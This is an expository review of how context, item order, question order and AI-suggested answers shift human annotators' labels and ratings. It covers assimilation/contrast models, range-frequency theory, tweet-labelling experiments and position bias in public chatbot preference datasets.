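Averaging explains why judgments move towards earlier material, but it cannot by itself explain why they sometimes move away. In 1992, Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed a model that allows for both. They describe it in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects* (Bless and Schwarz, 2010). According to the model, people who evaluate something form two mental representations on the spot, one of the thing itself (the target) and one of a standard to compare it with. Earlier material pulls the judgment closer (assimilation) when people include it in the target, and pushes it away (contrast) when they use it to build the standard.

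Bless and Schwarz state the model in words, but a simple arithmetic version is:

judgment = average of the target's features − average of the standard's features

A judgment of zero means "about as good as expected". Suppose the target's features score 4, 5 and 6, the standard's three features each score 5, and an earlier item brings to mind a feature that scores 9.

| What the annotator does with the 9 | Target | Standard | Judgment |
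|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Includes it in the target | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Uses it in the standard | 5 | 6 | −1 |

Contrast can also arise without a change in the standard. If the 9 would normally count as part of the target but the annotator deliberately leaves it out, the judgment falls from +1 to 0. Leaving it out affects only that target, whereas a changed standard affects everything the annotator compares with it.

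The effect shrinks as people consider more material, for the same reason as in belief sampling. With seven other features on each side instead of three, the 9 moves the judgment by half a point in either direction. Experiments support this. When the survey about marriage and life satisfaction also asked about work and leisure before the general question, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Bless and colleagues found in 2000 that reminding people of a politician caught in a scandal had less effect when they were also thinking of more of his colleagues.

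Many things influence whether someone includes the material or excludes it. Bless and Schwarz group these influences under three questions, which people usually answer without noticing.

Whether an earlier item pulls a judgment closer or pushes it away depends partly on why people think a thought came to mind. They normally assume that their thoughts are a reaction to whatever they are judging, so they include them in the judgment. In a 1993 experiment by Strack and colleagues, participants learned some words in what seemed to be a separate study and then formed an impression of a person. Their impressions moved towards the meaning of the words, unless the experimenters had first reminded them of the words, in which case the impressions moved away. In surveys, remembering the previous question does not by itself push answers away, because respondents see nothing improper about being influenced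 by an earlier part of the same conversation.

People also consider whether the earlier material describes the target. Thinking about a politician caught in a scandal makes people trust politicians in general less but other individual politicians more. Richard Nixon can be included in the category "politicians", but he can only serve as a comparison when people judge another individual, such as Newt Gingrich. Bless and Schwarz regard this relation between the context and the target as one of the most robust influences on whether a judgment moves toward the context or away from it.

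The third consideration is whether using the material suits the conversation. People try not to repeat themselves, and they can infer from a form's layout what would count as repetition. Answers to the marriage and life-satisfaction questions had a correlation of 0.59 when the questions appeared in separate boxes and 0.24 when they shared one, presumably because respondents then took the general question to mean "apart from your marriage". If an annotation screen asks about accuracy and then overall quality, annotators could likewise include accuracy in the overall rating or leave it out, depending on whether the two questions share a box.

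For preference data, the theory predicts something that simple averaging does not: a run of poor responses should raise an annotator's rating of the next response but lower a later rating of the AI model as a whole. The poor responses cannot be part of the next response, but they are part of the model's overall output.

This kind of contrast should have little effect on pairwise comparisons. Suppose response A scores 2 points above the standard and response B scores 1 point above it. If a run of excellent responses raises the standard by a point, A drops to 1 and B to 0, but A still leads by a point. Context can still affect the comparison by changing which qualities an annotator thinks about, which may favour one response over the other.

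Showing two responses side by side may also have its own effect on how annotators rate each one. In a 1987 experiment by Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman, people rated a face more favourably when it followed less attractive faces. When faces appeared in pairs, however, people rated a face less favourably if the one beside it was less attractive. If the same holds for responses, a poor response will raise the rating of the next one in a sequence but lower the rating of the one beside it on the screen.

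### Range–frequency theory

Someone who has to give a score from 1 to 5 also has to decide what the numbers mean. Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that people do this by locating each item within the set they are judging, in two ways at once. They consider how far it lies between the worst and best items (the range value) and what share of the other items it beats (the rank value, which Parducci called the frequency value). The judgment is a weighted average:

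judgment = w × range value + (1 − w) × rank value

range value = (quality − lowest quality) / (highest quality − lowest quality)

rank value = (rank from the bottom − 1) / (number of items − 1)

*Theories of contextual judgement* puts w at about 0.5, based on experimental evidence. The judgment lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying it by four and adding 1 converts it to a rating on a 1-to-5 scale. The table gives the ratings for a response of quality 5 in a weak batch and in a strong one.

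| | Batch of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | Batch of 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Range value | (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.80 | (5 − 4) / (9 − 4) = 0.20 |
| Rank value | (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75 | (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25 |
| Judgment, with w = 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| Rating | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The same response is rated 2.2 points lower on a five-point scale in the strong batch than in the weak one. Within either batch, a better response always gets a higher rating, so a developer who only compares responses from the same batch will rank them correctly. But the response of quality 8 in the strong batch gets 4.1, the same rating as the response of quality 5 in the weak batch, so a reward model trained on the pooled ratings would have to treat the two as equally good.

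This is the extreme case, in which annotators know only the five responses in front of them. Real annotators remember previous batches, have used chatbots themselves, and work from guidelines that may describe what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Suppose that annotators also rate two fixed examples, of quality 0 and quality 10, with every batch. The response then has a range value of 0.5 in both batches, which removes the effect of range. Its rank still differs (fifth of seven in the weak batch, third of seven in the strong one), but the anchors reduce the effect of rank too. Its ratings become about 3.3 and 2.7, so the gap shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.7.

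However, the examples shift annotators' judgments only if annotators treat them as part of the set being judged. In an experiment Brown reported in 1953, people judged other weights as lighter after judging a heavy one, but not after moving an equally heavy tray "out of the way". By the same reasoning, examples that annotators must rate should affect their judgments more than examples they scroll past in the guidelines, which may have little effect.

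Describing the scale more fully may also help. Tourangeau and Rasinski cite an experiment in which an effect of extreme anchors disappeared once every point on the scale had a label. Bless and Schwarz add that scales in objective units such as centimetres are less affected by shifting standards, because the units mean the same thing for every category of object. Answers to "How many factual errors does this response contain?" should therefore depend less on the batch than answers to "How accurate is it?"

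Something like the rank effect also appears when people sort things into categories. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people widen a category when clear members of it become scarce. Participants started to call neutral faces threatening as threatening faces became rarer, and to call harmless requests unethical as unethical ones became rarer. This happened even when the experimenters warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it. Annotators who look for harmful responses may start to flag milder ones as models improve, which would hide some of the improvement. But in simple visual tasks the shift reverses when people receive feedback on their answers, so annotators who are regularly corrected might not show it.

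### Whether any result could refute the theories

A theory that allows both assimilation and contrast may be able to explain any result. If a question about accuracy raises the ratings of overall quality that follow it, a defender of the inclusion/exclusion model can say that annotators included their thoughts about accuracy in the later judgment. If the ratings fall instead, the defender can say that annotators excluded those thoughts. This argument is circular when the only evidence for exclusion is the contrast that exclusion is supposed to explain.

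Some of the theorists' own remarks add to the worry. Tourangeau and Rasinski considered when an accessible belief sways people and when they reject it. They concluded in 1988 that "the answer must be that it depends", and that nobody had yet identified everything it depended on. Bless and Schwarz concede that a single influence can bear on more than one of their three questions, and that future research may require them to add more questions.

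The model's proponents reply that it specifies the conditions for each direction in advance, so experimenters can create those conditions and test whether the judgment moves as predicted. The best experiments keep the context material the same and change only how people classify it. In one, Bless and Schwarz asked some Germans which party Richard von Weizsäcker, their widely respected president, had belonged to for more than 20 years, and asked others which office set him apart from party politics. The first group then rated his party more favourably than the second group did, as the model predicts.

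A small change of wording can even reverse the direction of the effect. First-year students recalled a good or bad event from "the last two years" and then rated their current lives. Their ratings moved towards the event. When the instruction added "that is, before you came to the university", the ratings moved away from it. The extra words separated the students' old life from their new one and placed the event in the old one. Results like these could have come out the other way, so the explanation is not circular, at least when the experimenter controls how people classify the material.

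The model is harder to apply when nobody has controlled the classification. It usually predicts contrast between two individuals, which fits Gingrich and Dole but not Clinton and Gore. Perhaps respondents saw a president and his vice-president as a team. Wänke, Bless and Igou found in 2001 that reminding people of a shared party removed the contrast between a star politician and his colleagues. But removing contrast is not the same as producing assimilation, and Gingrich and Dole also shared a party.

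Replication results are also mixed. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments with thousands of participants, including the one on marriage and life satisfaction. In the original, asking about marriage first strengthened the correlation between marital and life satisfaction by 0.48 on a transformed scale called q. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the new result as −0.07, a small effect in the opposite direction. A fall in the correlation from 0.32 to about 0.26 would produce that figure.

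A defender could suggest that participants saw the two questions as a pair and avoided repeating themselves. The experiment with the boxes makes this explanation plausible, but it deserves credit only if someone tests it in a new experiment.

The effects of incidental words and numbers have also been hard to replicate. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people predicted that a larger share of a phone's sales would be in the United States when it was called the P97 than when it was called the P17 (58.1 against 51.9 per cent). Among 6,826 new participants, the figures were 49.9 and 49.0 per cent. A group of laboratories jointly repeated a classic 1979 experiment in which hostile words made a stranger seem more hostile, and did not find an effect large enough to detect routinely. An annotator's judgment is therefore unlikely to depend much on a stray word or number on the screen.

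Range–frequency theory has a better record, partly because it makes numerical predictions for simple tasks. Researchers have applied it well beyond weights and colours. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) used it to study how people judge the overall performance of hypothetical students from their exam scores, a task similar to rating responses. The evidence that rank matters is more contested in some areas. Putnam-Farr and Morewedge's salary experiments did not find an effect of rank, but *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* argues that those experiments were not designed to be powerful tests of rank, and that studies of related judgments provide strong evidence for its effect.

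Results that fit range–frequency theory may also fit a rival theory. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments in which making blue stimuli more or less common shifted what people called blue. Both range–frequency theory and a rival theory about how people adjust their criteria could predict the size and timing of the shift.

The theories do not settle whether careful annotators are less prone to context effects. Bless and Schwarz expect people who make more effort to show more contrast and less assimilation, with smaller effects overall because they consider more material. Tourangeau and Rasinski warn that more thought can at first enlarge an effect, since people who start from a biased sample of beliefs tend to recall more beliefs that agree with it. Only a nearly exhaustive search of their beliefs would correct the bias. Paying annotators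 to slow down could therefore shrink a context effect, enlarge it or change its direction.

The evidence most strongly supports contrast between ratings of similar items in a sequence. Predictions about how one question affects the next are less certain because they depend on how annotators interpret the relation between the two. To test the theories fairly, researchers would have to write down the expected results before collecting labels. The table lists five such predictions and the results that would contradict them.

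| Prediction | Theory | Contradicting result |
|---|---|---|
| A response gets a lower rating in a strong batch than in a weak one | Inclusion/exclusion, range–frequency | The ratings are equal, or the strong batch raises it |
| The same change of batch reverses few pairwise choices | Inclusion/exclusion, range–frequency | Choices often reverse, even between clearly unequal responses |
| Among evenly split pairs, context affects value-laden ones most | Belief sampling | Nearly identical pairs shift as much or more |
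| Rating fixed examples with every batch narrows the gap between batches | Range–frequency | The gap stays the same |
| Poor responses raise the rating of the next response but lower the rating of the whole model | Inclusion/exclusion | Both ratings move in the same direction |

Testing the first prediction requires showing different annotators the same response among different items. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) applied the ideas of assimilation and contrast to tweet labelling in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*. Everyone who labelled a given batch saw its tweets in the same order, so they could measure how labels changed over a session but not whether neighbouring tweets had pulled a tweet's label closer to theirs or pushed it away.

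## Labelling experiments that varied the order of items and questions

An annotator can label a tweet in a few seconds, so researchers can easily have many people label the same tweet under different conditions. This is much harder with pairs of long chatbot responses, which is why much of the evidence on context effects in annotation comes from people who flagged tweets, scored translations or described pictures. Some experiments changed the order of the questions about each item, and others changed the order of the items.

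### Hate speech first or offensive language first

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested whether the structure of a labelling task affects the labels. Slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, describe the set-up. Each of 1,007 members of Prolific, an online panel, labelled 20 tweets. Some chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen. Others first said whether the tweet contained hate speech, and saw the question about offensive language only if they answered no. The rest started with offensive language and saw the question about hate speech only if they answered yes. (Half the annotators could also answer "don't know".)

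*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the results, and the table gives its percentages for the two labels. The last column is the remainder, assuming each tweet counted towards only one category.

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

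Kern and colleagues write that "the converse was true" when the order switched, suggesting that each label was more common when its question came first. Hate speech followed that pattern, but offensive language was rarest when its question came first. The skipping rule probably explains the discrepancy. In the version that began with offensive language, the 33.8 per cent would be tweets that annotators called offensive but not hateful. Another 39.3 per cent would be both, so annotators would have called about 73 per cent of tweets offensive.

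The skipping rule also gave annotators a way to save effort. Answering "yes, hate speech" ended the questions about a tweet in one version, and answering "no, not offensive" ended them in the other. Each answer was most common in the version where it ended the questions, just as survey respondents learn to avoid answers that trigger more questions. The experiment shows that the structure of the task affects the labels, but it can't isolate the effect of question order, because the skipping rule changed along with the order.

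The slides also report an effect of item order. Annotators called a set of middling tweets hateful 51 per cent of the time after less hateful tweets and 33 per cent of the time after more hateful ones. This contrast effect of 18 percentage points is larger than any of the differences in the table. Eckman and colleagues present it only as "some evidence", without a standard error or the number of annotators behind each figure, so it's hard to know how reliable the estimate of its size is.

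### Five versions of one task

Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment without the skipping rule. They took 3,000 tweets from an older collection, deliberately including some on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They randomly assigned 917 Prolific members to one of five designs, and each person labelled up to 50 tweets. Each tweet had three annotators in each design. The table shows, for each design, how often annotators applied each label and how well a model trained on their labels performed.

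| Design | Offensive | Hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: for each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: for each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: hate speech for all 50 tweets, then offensive language for all 50 | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
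| E: offensive language for all 50 tweets, then hate speech for all 50 | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Annotators applied both labels least often in design A, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Perhaps people ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories side by side made them exaggerate the difference. The hate speech button also came first on the screen, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a sixth design with the buttons reversed, which would have measured the effect of button order.

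In designs D and E, annotators used each label less often when it was assigned to their second pass through the tweets, by 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. The order made less difference when annotators answered both questions about each tweet before moving to the next. Hate speech labels were 1.4 points less common when that question came second, and the rate for offensive language was almost the same in either order.

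The evidence for some of these differences is stronger than for others. Kern and colleagues report a t statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference between B and C, which is surprisingly high, since treating all 18,000 or so labels as independent gives about 2.1. Labels from the same person are not independent, and if annotators account for 3 per cent of the variation, as reported in the 2022 slides, the difference is less than one and a half standard errors. On the same assumption, the 4.6-point difference is about four standard errors, and the largest gaps between A and the other designs are more than six. So there is good evidence that the screen design changed the labels, but not that the order of two consecutive questions did.

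### What changed in the trained models

To see whether these differences affect a trained model, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model often used to classify text, separately on the labels from each design. Each training set contained the same 2,250 tweets, with three labels per tweet. They tested the models on the other 750 tweets, using labels from all five designs, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The accuracy in the table is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on tweets with and without the label.

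For offensive language, the model trained on design A was the least accurate, 3 points behind the model trained on C. For hate speech, accuracies ranged only from 68.1 to 70.4 per cent, and A was in the middle. Models generally did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from other designs. This is evidence against the idea that A did badly on offensive language because four-fifths of the test labels came from designs that asked the questions separately.

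The models' ability to rank tweets changed less. Kern and colleagues measured the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random tweet with the label than to a random tweet without it. It ranged from 84.6 to 86.6 per cent for offensive language and from 79.4 to 80.6 per cent for hate speech. A design that makes annotators more willing to flag tweets seems to affect how many tweets a model flags more than how it ranks them. This is fairly reassuring for reward models, which mostly need to rank items correctly.

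Predictions from models trained on different designs also agreed with each other more than the labels did. For hate speech, the majority labels agreed across designs at 0.48 to 0.60 and the models' predictions at 0.75 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement between designs was probably random noise from asking only three people, which training on thousands of labels smooths out. But for offensive language, training did not smooth out the difference between A and the rest. Predictions from the model trained on A agreed with the others at 0.68 to 0.75, while the other four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90.

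### Do labels drift over fifty tweets?

In 2024 Beck and colleagues used the same data to test whether a tweet's position in its batch of 50 affected its labels. They fitted a straight line and found that each step down the batch lowered the probability of a hate speech label by 0.057 percentage points and of an offensive language label by 0.090 points. The fiftieth tweet was therefore about 2.8 points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and about 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Both slopes were highly significant by their calculation, with standard errors of 0.015 and 0.016 points.

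Those standard errors are too small, because everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. If a vicious tweet happened to be third, it was third for all 15 of its annotators, so the data contain 44,550 labels but only 3,000 placements of a tweet. Adding annotators makes the estimate of how people react to each tweet more precise, but it doesn't even out which tweets came early and which came late.

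The standard error of a slope is roughly:

standard error = spread of the observations / (spread of the positions × √number of independent observations)

The positions 1 to 50 have a standard deviation of 14.4. Individual hate speech labels, which are 1 about 30 per cent of the time and otherwise 0, have a standard deviation of about 0.46. Treating every label as independent gives the published figure:

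0.46 / (14.4 × √44,550) = 0.00015

Now suppose that the share of annotators who would call a tweet hateful varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for a collection chosen to include both clear and disputed cases. The chance placement of 3,000 tweets then contributes:

0.30 / (14.4 × √3,000) = 0.00038

Adding the remaining disagreement between annotators brings the standard error to about 0.0004. The estimated slope for hate speech, 0.00057, is therefore 1.4 standard errors from zero, and chance could easily have produced it. The 95 per cent interval for the change from the first tweet to the fiftieth runs from a fall of nearly 7 percentage points to a rise of 1. The slope for offensive language is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, and the interval for the same change runs from a fall of about 8 points to a fall of about half a point.

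Beck and colleagues found that the slopes remained after controlling for the annotator, the batch and the design, but none of these controls accounts for the placement of tweets. Controlling for the tweet itself would, but it would also absorb the whole slope, because each tweet appeared in only one position. The estimated slopes are negative for both labels in all five designs, but these are not ten separate confirmations, because all five designs used the same placements. An unlucky arrangement would bias every slope in the same direction.

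Comparing designs D and E is a better test of whether people flag less as they go on, because both designs use the same tweets. The share of tweets flagged as offensive was 4.6 points lower when annotators judged offensiveness in the second half of the session. But by then they had already judged the same tweets for hate speech, so the drop may come from having answered a related question rather than from the length of the session.

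### Carry-over from one item to the next

Even if labels don't drift over a session, each item could still affect how the next is labelled. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for this in existing datasets by predicting each label from the annotator's previous label, while controlling for the correct answer or the best available stand-in for it. If annotators judge each item independently, the previous label should not improve the prediction.

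In tasks with two possible answers, annotators tended to switch answers from one item to the next. When reasonably accurate annotators judged which of two events happened first, the coefficient on the previous answer was −0.567 in log-odds. Someone who would give an answer 50 per cent of the time after the opposite answer would give it only about 36 per cent of the time after the same answer. The effect was weaker when they judged whether one sentence followed from another (−0.169, or 46 per cent instead of 50). Mathur and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they can't separate with their data. The previous item may make the next one look different by contrast, or annotators may expect the two answers to alternate, a form of the gambler's fallacy.

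Scores for machine translations instead moved toward the annotator's previous score. Annotators used a 100-point slider, and the best of them scored a translation 0.03 standard deviations higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in their previous score. For annotators who failed the quality checks, the figure was 0.19. Among the best annotators, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale.

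An effect of 0.03 sounds negligible, but it can add up when everyone sees the same order. A single annotator's scores averaged 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one, and averaging over 15 annotators reduced the difference only to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could in theory inflate a translation system's score by always placing its output after a good translation. (Giving each annotator a different random order turns this bias into noise.)

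Consecutive scores can also be correlated when one item has no influence on the next. If an annotator is in a generous mood for ten minutes, ten consecutive scores will be high. To rule this out, researchers have to choose the earlier items themselves, as Newell and Ruths (2016) did in *How One Microtask Affects Another*. Workers gave five descriptive words for each of ten images. The first five images differed between randomly assigned groups, and the last five were the same for everyone.

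Newell and Ruths measured the effect by training a classifier to predict, from a worker's words for the shared images, which images that worker had seen earlier. If the classifier is correct a fraction η of the time, the two groups' distributions of answers must differ by at least 2η − 1, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. The difference was at least 51 per cent in the first experiment, which corresponds to a classifier accuracy of about 76 per cent, and at least 31 per cent in the second, which used other images. The effect fell from 28 per cent on the first shared image to 12 per cent on the fifth, where it was still detectable.

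After a run of food pictures, workers used the word "food" less often and used more specific words, such as "spicy" or "cheese", more often. They had apparently started to take the general category for granted and look for what distinguished one dish from another, so the effect was neither simple assimilation nor simple contrast. Telling workers that a nutrition foundation or a cultural foundation had paid for the research had no measurable effect, but stating the purpose of the study and making workers repeat it had about as large an effect as the earlier images.

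These percentages are not comparable with a shift in votes between two responses, because the influence of earlier items can show up in many more ways in a free description than in a choice between two buttons. The experiment is still strong evidence that earlier items can change what people notice.

*Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels* (Shen, Lapedriza and Picard, 2019) used a similar design for ratings. Annotators rated how positive or negative a neutral face looked after two to four happy faces, or after the same number of sad or angry ones. Between 50 and 58 per cent of the neutral faces got a higher average rating after happy faces, and between 31 and 43 per cent got a lower one. The results lean towards assimilation, but with only about ten ratings per face in each condition, the difference was not significant for any single face. Some faces consistently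 showed contrast, however many faces came before them.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One annotator thought that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had started to look for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective. This would be a contrast effect, but the evidence is one person's recollection from an interview, so it is little more than a reason to run an experiment.

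### When the surrounding items are useful

Sometimes the earlier items are relevant, though everything above treats carry-over as an error. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019) cut recordings of people talking about their lives into 2,574 clips. Annotators rated the emotion in each clip, taking the clips either in the order they were spoken or in random order across all speakers. The speakers had also rated their own emotions.

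Ratings made in the natural order were slightly closer to the speakers' own. On how positive the speaker felt, the average gap was 1.14 points, compared with 1.20 in random order, for recordings made during exams, and 1.12 compared with 1.20 for those made afterwards. However, annotators who heard the clips in random order agreed with each other more, and a model given one clip at a time predicted their positivity ratings with less error (1.13 compared with 1.20). The natural-order ratings also reflected what annotators had learned from earlier clips, which the model did not have.

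The same distinction matters for chatbots. Earlier turns of a conversation help an annotator judge the latest response, and they can also be part of the reward model's input. An unrelated pair labelled ten minutes earlier does not help the annotator and is never part of that input. Scrambling the order of separate conversations should therefore not remove information, but scrambling the turns within one would.

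Higher agreement doesn't prove that labels are better either. In another of Shen and colleagues' experiments, annotators who saw faces in the same order agreed slightly more than those who saw them in different orders (0.250 against 0.219, where 0 is chance agreement). If a shared order pushes everyone's ratings the same way, it will make the ratings look more reliable.

### Telling contrast, assimilation, fatigue and learning apart

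Several things could make annotators flag fewer tweets as a session goes on. They may tire and stop noticing slurs, learn with practice not to flag harmless jokes, or find the next tweet mild compared with the 40 unpleasant ones they have just read. Each of these would produce the downward slope that Beck and colleagues reported, but only the first clearly makes the labels worse. The table shows what each explanation predicts and what kind of experiment could test it.

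| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast or assimilation | Ratings are lower (contrast) or higher (assimilation) after good items than after poor ones | Random groups judge the same item after good or poor items |
| Fatigue | Accuracy falls and low-effort answers become more common | The same items come early for some annotators and late for others, and researchers know the correct answers |
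| Learning | Accuracy rises and the influence of the previous item shrinks | The same items come early for some annotators and late for others, and researchers know the correct answers |

Fatigue and learning are hard to separate in tweet labelling because there is no agreed list of which tweets are truly offensive. They are a little easier to separate in translation scoring, where Mathur and colleagues could compare each annotator with the average of at least 15 others. The shrinking carry-over they found looks like learning. But fatigue can occur at the same time, since an annotator might use the scale more consistently while reading each translation less carefully.

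Contrast and assimilation may also cancel out. If half the annotators judge a face by comparison with the previous one and the other half let the previous face's mood carry over into their rating, the average may not change. Shen and colleagues found mixed results for different faces, which suggests that looking only at the average could hide some effects.

### When an AI suggests the answer

Many labelling projects now show annotators an AI's answer and ask them to check it. The suggestion is part of the context, and people may stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested how people handle such suggestions. They showed 2,784 annotators ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions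 themselves, so they controlled which were wrong.

Whether an annotator's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators didn't help either. Annotators who had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent, compared with 66 for those who only had to click). Among the 1,230 annotators who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors.

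These results don't measure anchoring directly, because every annotator saw a suggestion. Beck and colleagues found that annotators caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. The lower rate could mean that they deferred to the AI, or that they would have got those tables wrong on their own. In one table where the suggestion was correct but the rules were hard to apply, only 21 per cent of annotators accepted it, so they were not simply accepting every suggestion.

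In a hiring experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 participants to screen candidates for 16 occupations, unaided or with simulated AI recommendations that favoured some racial groups. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without recommendations, but followed a severely biased AI's recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. The source of a suggestion may also matter. Dolan (2026) describes a study in which experts were more likely to accept wrongly harsh decisions if they believed that an AI, not a human colleague, had made them.

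### From labels to preferences

Some of these results should matter less for pairwise comparisons. If annotators become more reluctant to call anything offensive, or change their standards in some other way, the change applies to both responses in a pair and need not affect which one they prefer. Fatigue would matter mainly by leading annotators to take shortcuts, such as picking the longer response.

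The tendency to switch answers could carry over fairly directly to preference labelling, since saying which of two events came first is also a choice between two options. An annotator who has just picked the left-hand response might be less inclined to pick the left again. If the software places responses on the left or right at random, this switching would add noise to the labels but wouldn't favour any kind of response.

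Changes in what people notice are more worrying. Suppose an annotator compares 20 pairs of programming answers, where one small mistake can ruin an answer, and then a pair of condolence letters. They may still be looking for mistakes and choose the letter with fewer mistakes over the kinder one. If the vendor sends out work in blocks by topic, many annotators will reach the letters in the same frame of mind, and the reward model will learn to favour correctness over kindness in condolence letters when that preference came from the order of the work.

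A suggested answer could do more harm, because the suggestion depends on the responses themselves. If the screen shows which response an AI judge prefers, and the judge is biased towards long answers, annotators who defer to it will reproduce that bias in their labels. Collecting more labels in the same way would only reinforce the bias in the reward model.

An experiment on carry-over between comparisons would follow Newell and Ruths by randomly assigning people to two groups that judge the same pairs after seeing different earlier pairs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 53 per cent, researchers would need about 4,400 independent judgments in each group. They could spread these over many pairs, provided that both groups judged the same ones.

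## Whether people favour the first or the second of two responses

Even an annotator with no earlier items in mind has to read one of the two responses first. A position effect is a tendency to favour the first or the second response regardless of its content. In surveys, the effect is typically about two percentage points, and its direction varies. Public preference datasets, which hold tens of thousands of human choices between chatbot responses, show small leans in both directions, but it is hard to tell how much of each lean comes from position.

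### Win shares in public datasets

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released human comparisons for about 9,100 tasks in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators compared the two responses to each task, and the label is the average of the three answers that agreed best. Response 2 won 41.6 per cent of tasks, Response 1 won 36.5 per cent, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, Response 2 won 53.3 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain its lead.

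Wang and colleagues offer two better explanations for the preference for Response 2. Stronger models may have written Response 2 more often than Response 1, or annotators may have a recency bias, so that the response they read last makes the stronger impression.

Annotators rated both responses before choosing between them, and the ratings also favoured the second. Response 2 got the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3 per cent of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9 per cent. So the preference can't come only from the moment of choosing, for example from a habit of clicking the right-hand button. Annotators could still have rated Response 2 higher either because a stronger model wrote it or because they read it second. The choices also correlated strongly with the ratings (0.90), so neither is much of an independent check on the other.

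Nearly three-quarters of the lean towards Response 2 comes from slight preferences. Annotators called Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5 per cent of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8 per cent, while the figures for stronger preferences are 23.1 and 21.7 per cent. If better models had often been in second place, they should have produced extra clear wins as well as narrow ones, whereas a small effect of position would mostly decide near-ties. This favours recency a little, but counting how often each model wrote Response 2 would be a much better test.

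The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is more than four times as large. It has 40,476 tasks, each scored from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). The average score was −0.003, which is almost no overall lean, but the averages for the dataset's four parts differ. The last column of the table gives each average divided by its standard error, treating the tasks as independent.

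| Part of the dataset | Tasks | Average preference | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | +0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | +0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | +0.042 | 2.2 |

The code annotators leaned towards Response 1, which cancelled out the slight leans towards Response 2 elsewhere. Perhaps a programmer who finds that the first solution works sees little reason to study another 2,000 characters of code. But the lean could also have arisen because stronger models appeared more often as Response 1, a kind of imbalance that Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a possible explanation for the dataset as a whole.

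*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 17,676 human votes on which of two models handled a social situation better. The second response won 43.6 per cent of votes and the first 39.2 per cent. This lean towards the second response is nearly the same as in HelpSteer2-Preference, even though these responses were short and annotators had to justify every choice in writing. The *Social Arena* figures are also raw shares, so they have the same ambiguity.

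*PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models and people judge attempts at persuasion, shows that the raw share of choices for each position can mislead. In most of the items that people saw, the correct answer came second, so anyone who judged well would have chosen the second option more often even without a position effect.

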